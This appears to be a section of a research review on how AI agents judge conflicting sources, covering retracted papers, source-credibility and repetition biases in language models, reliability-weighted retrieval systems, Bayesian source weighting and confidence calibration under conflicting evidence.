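Journals retract papers for many reasons, and some have little to do with whether a given statement is true. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, the notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review in 22%, duplicated or manipulated images in 17%, plagiarism in 11%, duplicate publication in 10%, and falsified or invented data in 7%. A notice can give several reasons.

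The agent should read the notice before deciding what to do, and always look for another source for the fact. If the problem is plagiarism or duplicate publication, the same material probably exists in an earlier paper, which the agent can check and cite instead. If the notice describes an error in one experiment, the paper's other results may still hold, but they need support from elsewhere. If it describes invented data, manipulated images or a paper mill, the agent shouldn't rely on any of the paper's own findings. The agent should be just as cautious if the notice is vague, because it can't tell how far the problem extends.

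Retracted papers also repeat facts from other work, such as a physical constant or the definition of a method. The retraction doesn't make these facts false. The agent should go to the original source for them, which would be better to cite anyway.

Sometimes a journal publishes a replacement for a retracted paper. One of the papers in Labenbacher's test was a large trial of the Mediterranean diet and heart disease, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. The journal retracted it in 2018 because the researchers had not assigned some participants to diets at random, and published a new analysis that reached a similar result. An agent should follow the retraction notice to the replacement and use the figures there, rather than quote the old analysis or discard the evidence altogether.

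Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools omit retracted papers or clearly flag them, and that general-purpose tools normally flag them, because people may ask about them for historical or methodological reasons. Flagging is the better default for an agent that answers both research and general questions. If a user asks what a retracted paper found, the agent can answer and mention the retraction in the same sentence. If a retracted paper is the only source the agent can find for a fact it needs, it should report the fact as unconfirmed, explain why the journal retracted the paper, and get the user's agreement before basing code or further conclusions on that fact.

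## Which sources do models believe when sources disagree?

When no erratum or retraction settles a disagreement, language models tend to believe institutions over individuals and well-known sources over obscure ones. But they can favor a claim that appears twice over one from a source they would otherwise prefer. Most of the evidence concerns general facts, shopping and academic search. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a coding agent believes official documentation over a forum answer when the two conflict.

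### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented facts and sources to isolate the effect of a source's name. They took 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions that were roughly equally plausible and that models could not have memorised. The invented sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts with names such as @GrantedMortal7505.

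Their measure compares a model's answers to the same question with and without named sources:

1. The model sees both descriptions without sources and has to choose answer A or B. The researchers record the probability it gives to A.
2. The model sees the same descriptions with a source named for each, and the researchers record the probability of A again.
3. The difference is the source preference. If the probability of A rises from 50% to 60% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account, the preference for the agency is 10 points.

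The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position.

All 13 open-weight models tested, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, preferred a description with a source to one without. The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Of the 13 models, 11 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. All the models also tended to prefer newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

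Which sources a model says it trusts doesn't reliably predict its answers. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually showed the same preference as before, but more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, they chose the other source.

A careful reader might decline to choose between two equally plausible descriptions without other evidence. The researchers repeated the test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. Seven of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 5%, whether or not the sources were named. Only Qwen2.5 14B gave it more than 50% when the sources were named.

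### Why repetition beats a better source

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media accounts, the strongest kind of source against the weakest, and gave the social media side extra support in three ways:

- *Two accounts, two copies.* The same description appeared twice, each time under a different account. Preferences shifted by an average of 33.9 points, and every model now favoured social media.
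- *Two accounts, one copy.* The description appeared once, with both accounts named above it. The average shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government agency.
- *One account, two copies.* The same account's description appeared twice. The average shift was 30.0 points, and every model favoured the repeated description.

The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of sources. The number of sources should matter more, because a second source may add evidence that another copy of the same statement does not. Technical search results often contain copies, such as mirrored manuals and tutorials that borrow from each other. An agent could give an outdated instruction more weight simply because many sites copied it before the software changed.

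Instructing models to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced its effect, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers when a description appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

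The training examples involved only newspapers and individuals, yet the improvement carried over to other kinds of source. But the researchers tried the method on only one small model, with the same kind of invented table throughout. Unlike a typical agent, none of the 13 models could reason step by step before answering or look anything up.

### Recognising the kind of disagreement

Choosing the more credible source makes sense only if one of the answers is wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* describes five situations and how to respond to each. The study's questions are about general topics, so the technical examples in this table are illustrations.

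| Situation | Technical example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Two manuals give the same limit, one as 1 MiB and the other as 1,048,576 bytes | Give the answer plainly |
| Complementary answers | Two pages give different timeouts, one for the client and one for the server | Combine them and explain where each applies |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Two performance studies disagree about which database is faster | Present both sides neutrally |
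| Outdated information | An old page gives a limit that a later release raised | Give the newer answer, and mention the old one if useful |
| Misinformation | A blog describes a parameter that never existed | Disregard it and answer from reliable sources |

The researchers gave five models the search results for each question, with web addresses and any available publication dates, and asked them to identify the situation. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Qwen2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

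In a second test, the models answered the questions and another model judged whether each reply suited the situation. Its judgments matched human ones in 89% of a sample of 100. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of replies were suitable, compared with 88% to 91% when the prompt included the correct situation. The models could usually write the right kind of reply, but they often misjudged which kind was right.

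Real disputes were the hardest case. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, handled only 36.2% of them suitably, often because it presented only one view or strongly favoured one. Having the model identify whether and how the sources conflicted before answering raised this to 73.3%. The same step raised the rate only from 74.2% to 75.8% for outdated information and misinformation, and slightly lowered it when there was no conflict.

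When facts were outdated, models typically erred by hedging. Asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model presented an old figure and a slightly higher one from another source as if the sources disagreed. On questions with a single right answer, 87% to 92% of ordinary replies contained it, so a reply could include the right fact and still leave the user unsure of it. A coding agent creates the same problem when it reports a dispute about a parameter because one page is out of date.

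These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Training can also help small models judge the evidence before they answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to write a verdict on each document, name the kind of conflict, and then answer or decline. They scored the models on declining when the documents couldn't support an answer, where 1 means declining in exactly the right cases. The untrained models scored at most 0.43 and the trained ones at least 0.83. The unanswerable questions used in training and testing came largely from the same earlier dataset, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar material.

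### What research agents choose

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on research agents. The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, a live web search and 4,822 requests, 2,536 for academic papers and the rest for products and hotels. They compared results that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated every list so that each result appeared in each position.

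All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others in each of the three areas. To test whether the site's name itself had an effect, the researchers swapped the names and addresses of two results but kept their titles and text the same. In the academic searches, the models chose the same paper 8.8 to 21.4 points more often when it appeared under a site they preferred.

A preferred site could also outweigh a better match. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the model chose only one of them. Across models and areas, the model typically chose the weaker result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the stronger one came from an avoided site, but 2% of the time when the reverse was true. Some of this gap may reflect differences in quality that the list of requirements didn't capture, but the swapped names show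 that the site itself matters.

Models may learn such preferences as a shortcut. The researchers trained three small models on choices between products, and an invented seller offered the better product in 80% of the examples. Afterwards, the models chose that seller 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. Models could similarly favor a site that was usually right in training, even on pages where it is wrong.

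Models favored certain shops more strongly when information was missing. When a request specified a price that the product descriptions left out, models sometimes assumed that a preferred shop would be cheap. Adding the same price to both descriptions reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the web address was unrelated to the price had almost no effect. This suggests that an agent using technical references would benefit more from finding a missing version number than from being told to ignore a site's reputation.

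Models' preferences among journals depend partly on each journal's expertise in the paper's subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) tested 12 older models, including GPT-4.1 mini, on pairs of papers with the same content but different journal or conference names. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. But for papers on computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above WMT, a machine translation conference.

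Khan and colleagues also found less agreement among models about popularity than Schuster and colleagues did. Some models preferred news accounts with more followers, and others preferred those with fewer. Prompting the models to ignore the source mostly failed.

Both studies measured which item a model picked, not which claim it believed. An agent could pick a paper from a favoured site and still reject its conclusion after reading it.

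### What coding agents choose

There is evidence about which sources coding agents open, but little about which they believe. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* covers 557 real coding sessions. Instruction files accounted for 35.4% of the agents' contacts with documentation, while API references accounted for only 1.3%. After a failed command, test or build, agents next read code in 31% of 2,034 cases and documentation in 5.4%.

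Agents may read code first because they trust it more, or because a failure often points to a particular line. The study counted only files inside the project. Documentation for outside libraries is usually on the web, so the study couldn't show whether an agent read it or chose a forum instead.

The search tool partly determines which sources a model believes, because the model can't weigh a forum answer that the tool never returns. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in the search results of ChatGPT and Grok, but they were absent from Claude's.

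The chatbots then cited pages from sites that were more popular than those in their search results overall. Amani and colleagues call these sites more authoritative based on the Tranco ranking, which reflects a site's popularity rather than its accuracy, so a large forum can outrank the website of the small team that maintains a library.

None of these studies tested technical sources directly. To do so, researchers could take two different values for a parameter and attribute them to official documentation, source code, a forum answer, a blog and a paper, with each source right equally often. The results from invented sources suggest that a model would favour an official page over a post by an unknown user, but for technical questions this is a guess, and an agent that can run the code may behave differently.

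### Recent, high-ranked and machine-written pages

Some models favour a page because it has a recent date. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance to a question. They then added invented dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and asked for a new ranking. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the set of questions, and one passage moved 95 places.

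These figures probably overstate the bias. The top ten began with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten look newer. In a second test, four of the models chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, which reversed up to 25% of choices on average. They didn't run a comparison in which both passages had the same date, so some of these reversals may be noise too. Larger models changed less. All seven models date from 2023 and 2024.

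A result's position can also affect whether a model picks it, so Song and colleagues rotated their lists. Because their figures correct for position, they don't show how much an agent favors the result its search tool ranks first.

Machine-written pages are common in search results. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) used a detector to check 10,232 sites that Bing returned for the titles of WikiHow how-to articles. The detector flagged 10% of them as mostly machine-written, and those sites didn't rank significantly lower than the others. The share may be different for programming questions.

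Search methods may favour machine-written pages. According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), earlier studies found that embedding-based search ranks machine-written text above human text with a similar meaning. Keyword search favoured human text when people wrote the query, but machine-written text when a model had rephrased it. Agents write most of their own queries, so both methods could favour machine-written pages when they search.

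A page written by a model may repeat that model's outdated memory. If an agent finds three such pages that agree with what it remembers, they may agree only because they contain the same kind of mistake.

### When prestige and recency help

Developers could shape these preferences deliberately. OpenAI's Model Spec gives tool output no authority by default, but that rule is about which instructions to follow, not which of two pages to believe. Anthropic trains its models on a similar kind of document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. It is unknown whether either document changes which sources a model believes. Both OpenAI models in Song's experiment had clear source preferences, and none of the three experiments that varied source names included Claude.

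Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Prestige is a good guide when an institution decides the fact or has special access to it. IANA assigns DHCP option numbers, so its register outweighs any number of tutorials. A library's maintainers likewise know which behaviour they intend to support. A site's traffic or follower count is much weaker evidence, because neither depends on whether a particular page is correct.

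Even a page from the right institution may lack the detail a task needs. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on 500 tasks, includes a case involving Siphon, a Python library for downloading weather data. The agent had to make the library fetch measurements from all stations at once, which depended on how a server in Iowa handled requests. It searched for the server's source code, but the search returned the official help page, which said a request could contain "just a timestamp".

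The agent took this literally and left out the station in some requests. The change failed the tests because the server's code handled special cases that the help page didn't describe. The official page was correct in what it covered, but the agent mistook its general description for a full specification.

Less prestigious sources sometimes contain information that official ones leave out. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026) describes a tool that compiles documentation from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The official documentation lacked 34.4% of the pieces of information in the tool's output. This additional information isn't necessarily correct, because the tool made mistakes, especially about less popular functions. But an agent that ignored forums altogether would miss useful answers.

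Recency helps when a fact changes over time, the user wants the current state, and both sources describe the same thing. The date also has to apply to the fact, not just the page. Fang and colleagues point out that most page updates are minor, and even a corrected typo can reset the "last updated" date.

*BeyondSWE* describes another case in which an agent failed because it relied on newer information. The agent had to fix a problem in behave-django, which connects a testing tool to the web framework Django. The project used an old version of Django, but the agent assumed a newer one and searched for information about that. It then changed the `_pre_setup` method to the newer pattern, in which the method belongs to the test class instead of each individual test. The old version couldn't work with this, so the tests failed. The agent could have found the right version by checking the installed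 packages.

In the same benchmark, web access still raised the average score of seven of the eight models, although scores fell in 10 of the 32 combinations of model and task type. A prompt explaining how to search and check the results raised GPT-5.4's average score in Codex from 48.5 to 56.7.

When a question is about installed software, a newer date is a reason to prefer one page over another only if both describe the installed version. Agents should give little weight to the number of pages that repeat a claim unless their authors checked it independently.

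## How can an agent work out how much weight each source deserves?

A source's reliability is the probability that what it states on a given kind of question is correct. The kind of question matters because a manual can be right about nearly every default value and still leave out how a server handles special cases. An agent can convert each source's reliability into odds and multiply the odds together, but the result is only sensible if the agent knows which sources copied each other and which version each one describes.

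### Turning reliability into odds

Suppose an agent needs a library's default timeout, which is how long the library waits for a reply before giving up. The value is either 30 or 60 seconds, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. The official page gives 30 seconds and three blogs give 60. The agent rates the official page's reliability at 0.9 and each blog's at 0.7.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest when written with odds:

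*new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the value is 30 ÷ chance of this evidence if it is 60)*

If the official page has a reliability of 0.9, it gives 30 with a probability of 0.9 when the default is 30, and by mistake with a probability of 0.1 when the default is 60. A page that gives 30 therefore multiplies the odds for 30 by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. In general, a source with reliability *r* multiplies the odds for its answer by *r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

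Each blog multiplies the odds for 60 seconds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. If the three authors made their mistakes independently, the agent can multiply the three factors together to get 12.7. The odds for 60 seconds are then 12.7 to 9, a probability of 59%.

This is equivalent to a weighted vote. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the official page gets 2.20 votes and each blog gets 0.85, or 2.54 for all three. A source with a reliability of 0.5 gets no vote because it is no better than a coin toss, and a source below 0.5 counts against its own answer.

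A small change in one reliability estimate would reverse this result. If the official page's reliability were 0.93 instead of 0.9, its odds would be 13.3 and 30 seconds would be the more likely value. An agent rarely knows a source's reliability to within three percentage points, so it should treat 59% as close to even.

### Copies and versions

The three blogs are strong evidence only if each author found the value independently. If all three copied the same tutorial, the agent should count them as one source. The odds in favor of 30 seconds are then 9 to 2.33, a probability of 79%.

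An agent often can't tell whether sources copied from each other, but even a small chance of copying matters. Three independent blogs would all be wrong only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), whereas three copies of one text would all be wrong 30% of the time. If the agent thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance that all three came from one text, the evidence for 30 and 60 seconds would be almost evenly balanced. At a 50% chance, the probability of 30 seconds would be 74%. Language models tend to give repetition too much weight. Schuster and colleagues found that a repeated claim outweighed a better source.

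The official page may also describe a different version from the one installed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the maintainers changed the default between the two versions. The page gives the right value for the installed version if it was right and the value stayed the same (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), or if it was wrong and the value changed to the one on the page (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). Its reliability falls to 0.74, and its odds fall from 9 to 2.85.

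| What the agent assumes | Odds for 30 | Odds for 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent blogs | 9 | 12.7 | 59% for 60 seconds |
| Three blogs that copied one text | 9 | 2.33 | 79% for 30 seconds |
| The same, with an official page for another version | 2.85 | 2.33 | 55% for 30 seconds |

The sources gave the same values in all three rows. Finding the page for the installed version would raise the probability that 30 seconds is correct from 55% to 79%, so it would help more than a better estimate of how reliable blogs are.

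These figures depend on several assumptions:

- *There are only two possible values.* Suppose there were eleven, and wrong sources were equally likely to give any of the ten wrong ones. Three independent authors would then rarely make the same mistake, and the probability of 60 seconds would be 99%. If the blogs were copies, 30 seconds would still be ahead at 74%.
- *Mistakes are independent unless someone copied.* An outdated default breaks this assumption. Three authors who each tested the old version would all publish the same old value without having seen each other's work. The agent should count them roughly once in this case too.
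- *The blogs describe the installed version.* If they don't, their reliability falls in the same way as that of the official page.
- *Nothing favours either value at the start.* An agent might want to begin with what the model remembers, but the model may have learned the value from the same blogs. Counting its memory as a separate source would then count the blogs twice.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

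The reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 are invented for this example. An agent with an answer key could measure each source's reliability by counting how often it is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate reliability without an answer key. In their problem, several clinicians had assessed the same patients and disagreed, and nobody knew the right answers. Researchers later applied the same idea to websites and databases, and called it truth discovery.

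A simple version works like this:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Take a weighted vote on each question.
3. Estimate each source's reliability as the share of its answers that match the winning ones.
4. Turn these reliabilities into new weights, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Dawid and Skene's method keeps a probability for every possible answer instead of choosing one. It also estimates a source's error rate separately for each true answer. This would suit an old manual better than a single reliability figure, because the manual rarely lists a function that never existed but often lacks one that exists now.

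Suppose the official page and the three blogs each give values for ten settings. Each blog is wrong about a different three settings, nine in all, and the official page is wrong only about the tenth. For every setting, three correct sources outvote the wrong one. After one round, the method arrives at the correct reliabilities of 0.9 for the official page and 0.7 for each blog.

Now suppose the blogs copied one tutorial and share the same three mistakes. The blogs outvote the official page on every setting where they differ. The method gives the blogs a reliability of 1.0 and the official page 0.6, although the true figures are still 0.7 and 0.9. A second round gives the blogs even more weight.

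Comparing the same sources on more settings wouldn't help if all the sources shared the error. When each question has two possible answers, sources with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 produce the same pattern of agreement as sources with reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 if every true answer is reversed. The method therefore has to assume that sources are mostly right, and their answers can't confirm this assumption.

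Detecting copies solves part of the problem. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) adds copy detection to truth discovery, using the fact that a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose two blogs are each right 70% of the time, and there are ten equally likely wrong values. Both would be right 49% of the time if they were independent and 70% of the time if one copied the other, so a shared correct value is only 1.4 times as likely under copying. They would give the same wrong value 0.9% of the time if independent and 30% of the time if one copied the other, so a shared mistake is 33 times as likely under copying.

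An agent with only four pages has too few answers for such statistics, but it can check the pages directly for signs of a common origin, such as identical example code, the same unusual variable name, a repeated typo or a link to the same tutorial.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies truth discovery to language models in a system called RA-RAG. The system generates test questions from the documents and has a model answer each one separately from each source. It discards answers that the retrieved text doesn't support, groups the rest by meaning, and runs the voting loop. When a user later asks a question, it goes through the sources from most to least reliable and takes a weighted vote among the first four that have something relevant.

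In one case, two sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series and one gave November 2017, which was correct. A majority vote chose 2018. RA-RAG chose 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the third at 0.89. In a test with 1,000 sources, using only four cut the amount of text processed by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

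These sources were simulated, and the researchers used older models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. In another test, they made one to seven of nine sources mostly false. A plain vote became much less accurate with more than four false sources, while RA-RAG held up well. This approach can work when false sources give different wrong answers, because the reliable ones may still form the largest group, but it can't be expected to work when most sources repeat the same outdated value.

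Hwang and colleagues also tried three real sources, two politicians and a news account on X, using Google News to check their claims. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checking. The researchers warn that specialised topics are harder because there are few other sources to compare. For example, a little-used software library may have only one manual and a handful of posts.

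An agent working with software can often check some of a source's claims directly. If a manual covers both a local library and a remote server, the agent can compare the manual's local defaults with the installed code and use the result to judge its claims about the server. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If nine of ten values match, the manual's true reliability could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%.

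### Systems that weigh what they retrieve

The simplest way to account for reliability in a search is to give each type of source a fixed weight by hand. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by such a weight: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.9 would therefore score 0.45 and rank below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of only 0.5, which would score 0.475. In a search for documentation, the same rule could rank an official page for the wrong version above a forum answer for the right one.

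*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates credibility from how closely the retrieved documents resemble each other. It converts the documents into embeddings and assumes that an unseen "true" document lies close to most of them. For any three documents A, B and C, it estimates A's squared distance from the true document as half of (AB + AC − BC), where each pair of letters stands for the squared distance between those two documents. It gives more weight to documents with a smaller estimated distance, either by adding a credibility label to the prompt or by adjusting the model's attention to their text.

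This is a poor fit for technical references, because two pages that differ only in the timeout would have almost the same embedding. Adila and colleagues also acknowledge that CrEst can give unreliable documents high scores when most of the results are unreliable.

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) focuses more on what a system should do when its sources conflict. The paper's system uses a small model to rate how strongly each passage supports each possible answer. It divides a total weight of 1 between those answers and an undecided share. When passages support different answers, it moves part of the conflicting weight to the undecided share. The system gives a direct answer if that share is then below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and otherwise declines to give a definite answer.

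A weakness of this method is that the order in which the system processes sources can change its response, as the timeout example shows. Suppose each passage assigns 0.8 to its own value and leaves 0.2 undecided. The published formulas give an undecided share of 0.42 for the official page and one blog, so the system would explain the disagreement. Adding the other two blogs lowers the share to 0.08, and the system would simply answer 60 seconds. If it processed the three blogs first and the official page last, the share would be 0.48, and it would explain the disagreement.

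The outcome therefore depends on the order of the passages, and copies count as separate evidence. These results are calculated from the formulas, and Hossain and colleagues don't report testing for them. They acknowledge that their system treats all passages as equally reliable, and suggest adding source credibility in future work.

*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) introduces CARE-RAG, which also handles conflicting evidence without estimating the reliability of individual sources. A model first writes several different answers from memory, then removes irrelevant material from the retrieved text. A smaller model, trained on DeepSeek's judgments, compares the answers with the remaining text and reports any conflict. The main model uses the report and the evidence to write the final answer.

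| System | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Source-aware reranking | 10 queries on 120 health documents | Relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, and deliberately misleading ones fell from 32% to 28% |
| CrEst, using labels in the prompt | Four sets of short-answer questions, with Mistral 7B | Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 7 points over ordinary retrieval |
| EvidentialRAG | Questions with unreliable or contradictory search results | Replies with unsupported claims fell from 45.3% to 34.8%, and recognised conflicts rose from 35.2% to 51.2%, compared with the best rival |
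| CARE-RAG | Five question sets, with open and commercial models | 3.8 points more exact matches on average than the best rival |

The reranking result is the weakest evidence. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used ten queries and did no significance test. They also labelled all the misleading documents as AI-generated or user-generated, so the method was bound to rank them lower. Even so, two of the ten queries returned two misleading documents instead of one. An attacker who gave a false document a respectable label would escape the penalty.

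Adila and colleagues report a gain of up to 26.86 points, but this appears to come from combining CrEst with InstructRAG, a separate prompting technique. On one question set, InstructRAG alone raised Mistral Nemo's accuracy from 45.6% to 64.8%, and adding CrEst raised it to 72.5%. CrEst's effect also varied widely between question sets. With labels in the prompt, it raised Gemma 7B's accuracy from 48.8% to 70.3% on one set and lowered it from 26.6% to 22.6% on another.

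EvidentialRAG gave no definite answer to 39.2% of the difficult questions, compared with 25.1% for the best competing system, so it may have made fewer unsupported claims partly because it answered less often. The two systems were about equally accurate on ordinary questions from the same benchmark. A language model judged the replies, and the researchers adjusted the model's figures after people checked a sample of 200 replies.

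Removing the conflict report from CARE-RAG lowered its score by 0.6 to 3.7 points, depending on the model and question set, so other steps account for much of its advantage. Before running the tests, the researchers had to correct the answer keys. In a sample of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a widely used set, they found 240 with outdated or mismatched answers, most of them outdated. An agent that measures reliability against an old answer key could therefore penalise up-to-date sources.

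None of the four systems estimates reliability for a particular software version, and none of the tests used technical documentation. A developer could combine their useful parts by filtering pages by version and grouping copies before applying weights. Hand-assigned weights are acceptable if the developer can see and change them, but they are guesses until someone compares them with known answers.

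### Measuring confidence

After weighing its sources, an agent should be able to state how likely its answer is to be right. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

The most common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The first group has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

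Another measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The agent in this example would score 0.222. Lower is better on both measures.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) shows that a low calibration error doesn't mean that confidence follows the evidence. Suppose an agent has the relevant page for half its questions, and is right 90% of the time with the page and 50% of the time without it. If it always states 70% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. An agent that stated 90% with the page and 50% without it would have the same calibration error but a better Brier score, 0.17 instead of 0.21.

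Li and colleagues gave models the same questions with different pieces of the evidence missing and measured how often they answered each version correctly. They then trained the models to predict this success rate before answering. The training improved the Brier score for every model and dataset, in one case lowering Kimi K2.6's from 0.184 to 0.134. But the experiment didn't test sources that contradict each other.

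How researchers measure a model's confidence also matters. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, ask it to state a percentage, or infer confidence from behaviour such as hedging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly calibrated on another.

### Does confidence fall when sources conflict?

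A model's confidence usually falls when sources conflict, but by much less than its accuracy does. The most direct evidence comes from *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026), which tested six open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question had one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. The paper measured the models' confidence from the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no".

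| Pages the model saw | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Correct page, then wrong page | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Wrong page, then correct page | 71.4% | 0.168 |
| Wrong page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |

Adding the wrong page after the correct one lowered accuracy by 9 points and average confidence by 5, while putting it first lowered accuracy by 20 points and confidence by only 6. The last row matters most for an agent with a single outdated page, because the agent has no conflicting page to compare it with. In that condition, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

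Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11% and 25% of answers, depending on the model. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes with nearly 100% confidence if the correct page came first, and no with nearly 100% confidence if it came second. The models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning. Order had much less effect on the overall accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the newest models.

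The confidence percentages that models state can be even less responsive to conflicting sources. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a correct passage, either alone or with two passages that contradicted it. The models made more mistakes with the contradicting passages, but their average stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

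*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that models checking factual claims were most confident when PubMed, Google and Wikipedia all supported the same verdict, and least confident when none of them agreed. But the study measured confidence for each source's verdict, so confidence may have been lower because some claims were harder to judge, not because the models reacted to a conflict.

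There is less evidence on larger models. In *ConflictScore* (2026), three frontier models wrote short reports from contradictory passages on 100 topics. They often took one side, and detailed instructions to point out disagreements helped only a little. The test measured what the models wrote, not how confident they were.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became overconfident when they could search the web, but its figures are inconsistent. GPT-5 answered 90.7% of the questions correctly with search. Even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been about 0.09, yet the reported error is 0.17. The result is therefore weak evidence about either model.

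Training can help a model adjust its confidence to the passages it reads. Liu and colleagues trained four small models on about 2,000 examples in which the model first judged whether each passage was useful and whether the passages agreed. This lowered calibration error from about 0.41 to 0.30 on average. However, one rule behind the training requires the model to fall back on its own memory when passages conflict. This rule is unsuitable for software that changes, because the model's memory may be the most outdated source.

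Han and colleagues trained a separate program to predict when a model was confidently wrong, then combined that prediction with the model's confidence. When the wrong page came first and the system answered only the quarter of questions it ranked safest, accuracy was 14 points higher than with confidence alone. But they trained a different program for each arrangement of pages, and a working agent wouldn't have the information to pick the right one.

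A model's confidence may barely change when its sources conflict, so an agent needs another way to detect the conflict. It can extract an answer from each source separately, before reading them together, and compare the answers. It can also repeat the question with the sources in reverse order. If the answer changes, the agent should treat the question as unresolved, however confident it was each time.

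## When should an agent test a claim instead of reading more?

An agent should test a claim when the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the effort of a reliable check that could prevent it. In the timeout example, comparing four web pages left the agent only 55% sure that the default was 30 seconds. Printing the default from the installed library would give the answer in a few seconds.

### The checks, from cheapest to dearest

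| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the installed package's source or type definitions (files that list each function's inputs and outputs) | Whether a function exists, its default values, how it handles special cases | How a remote service behaves, or whether the maintainers intended the behaviour |
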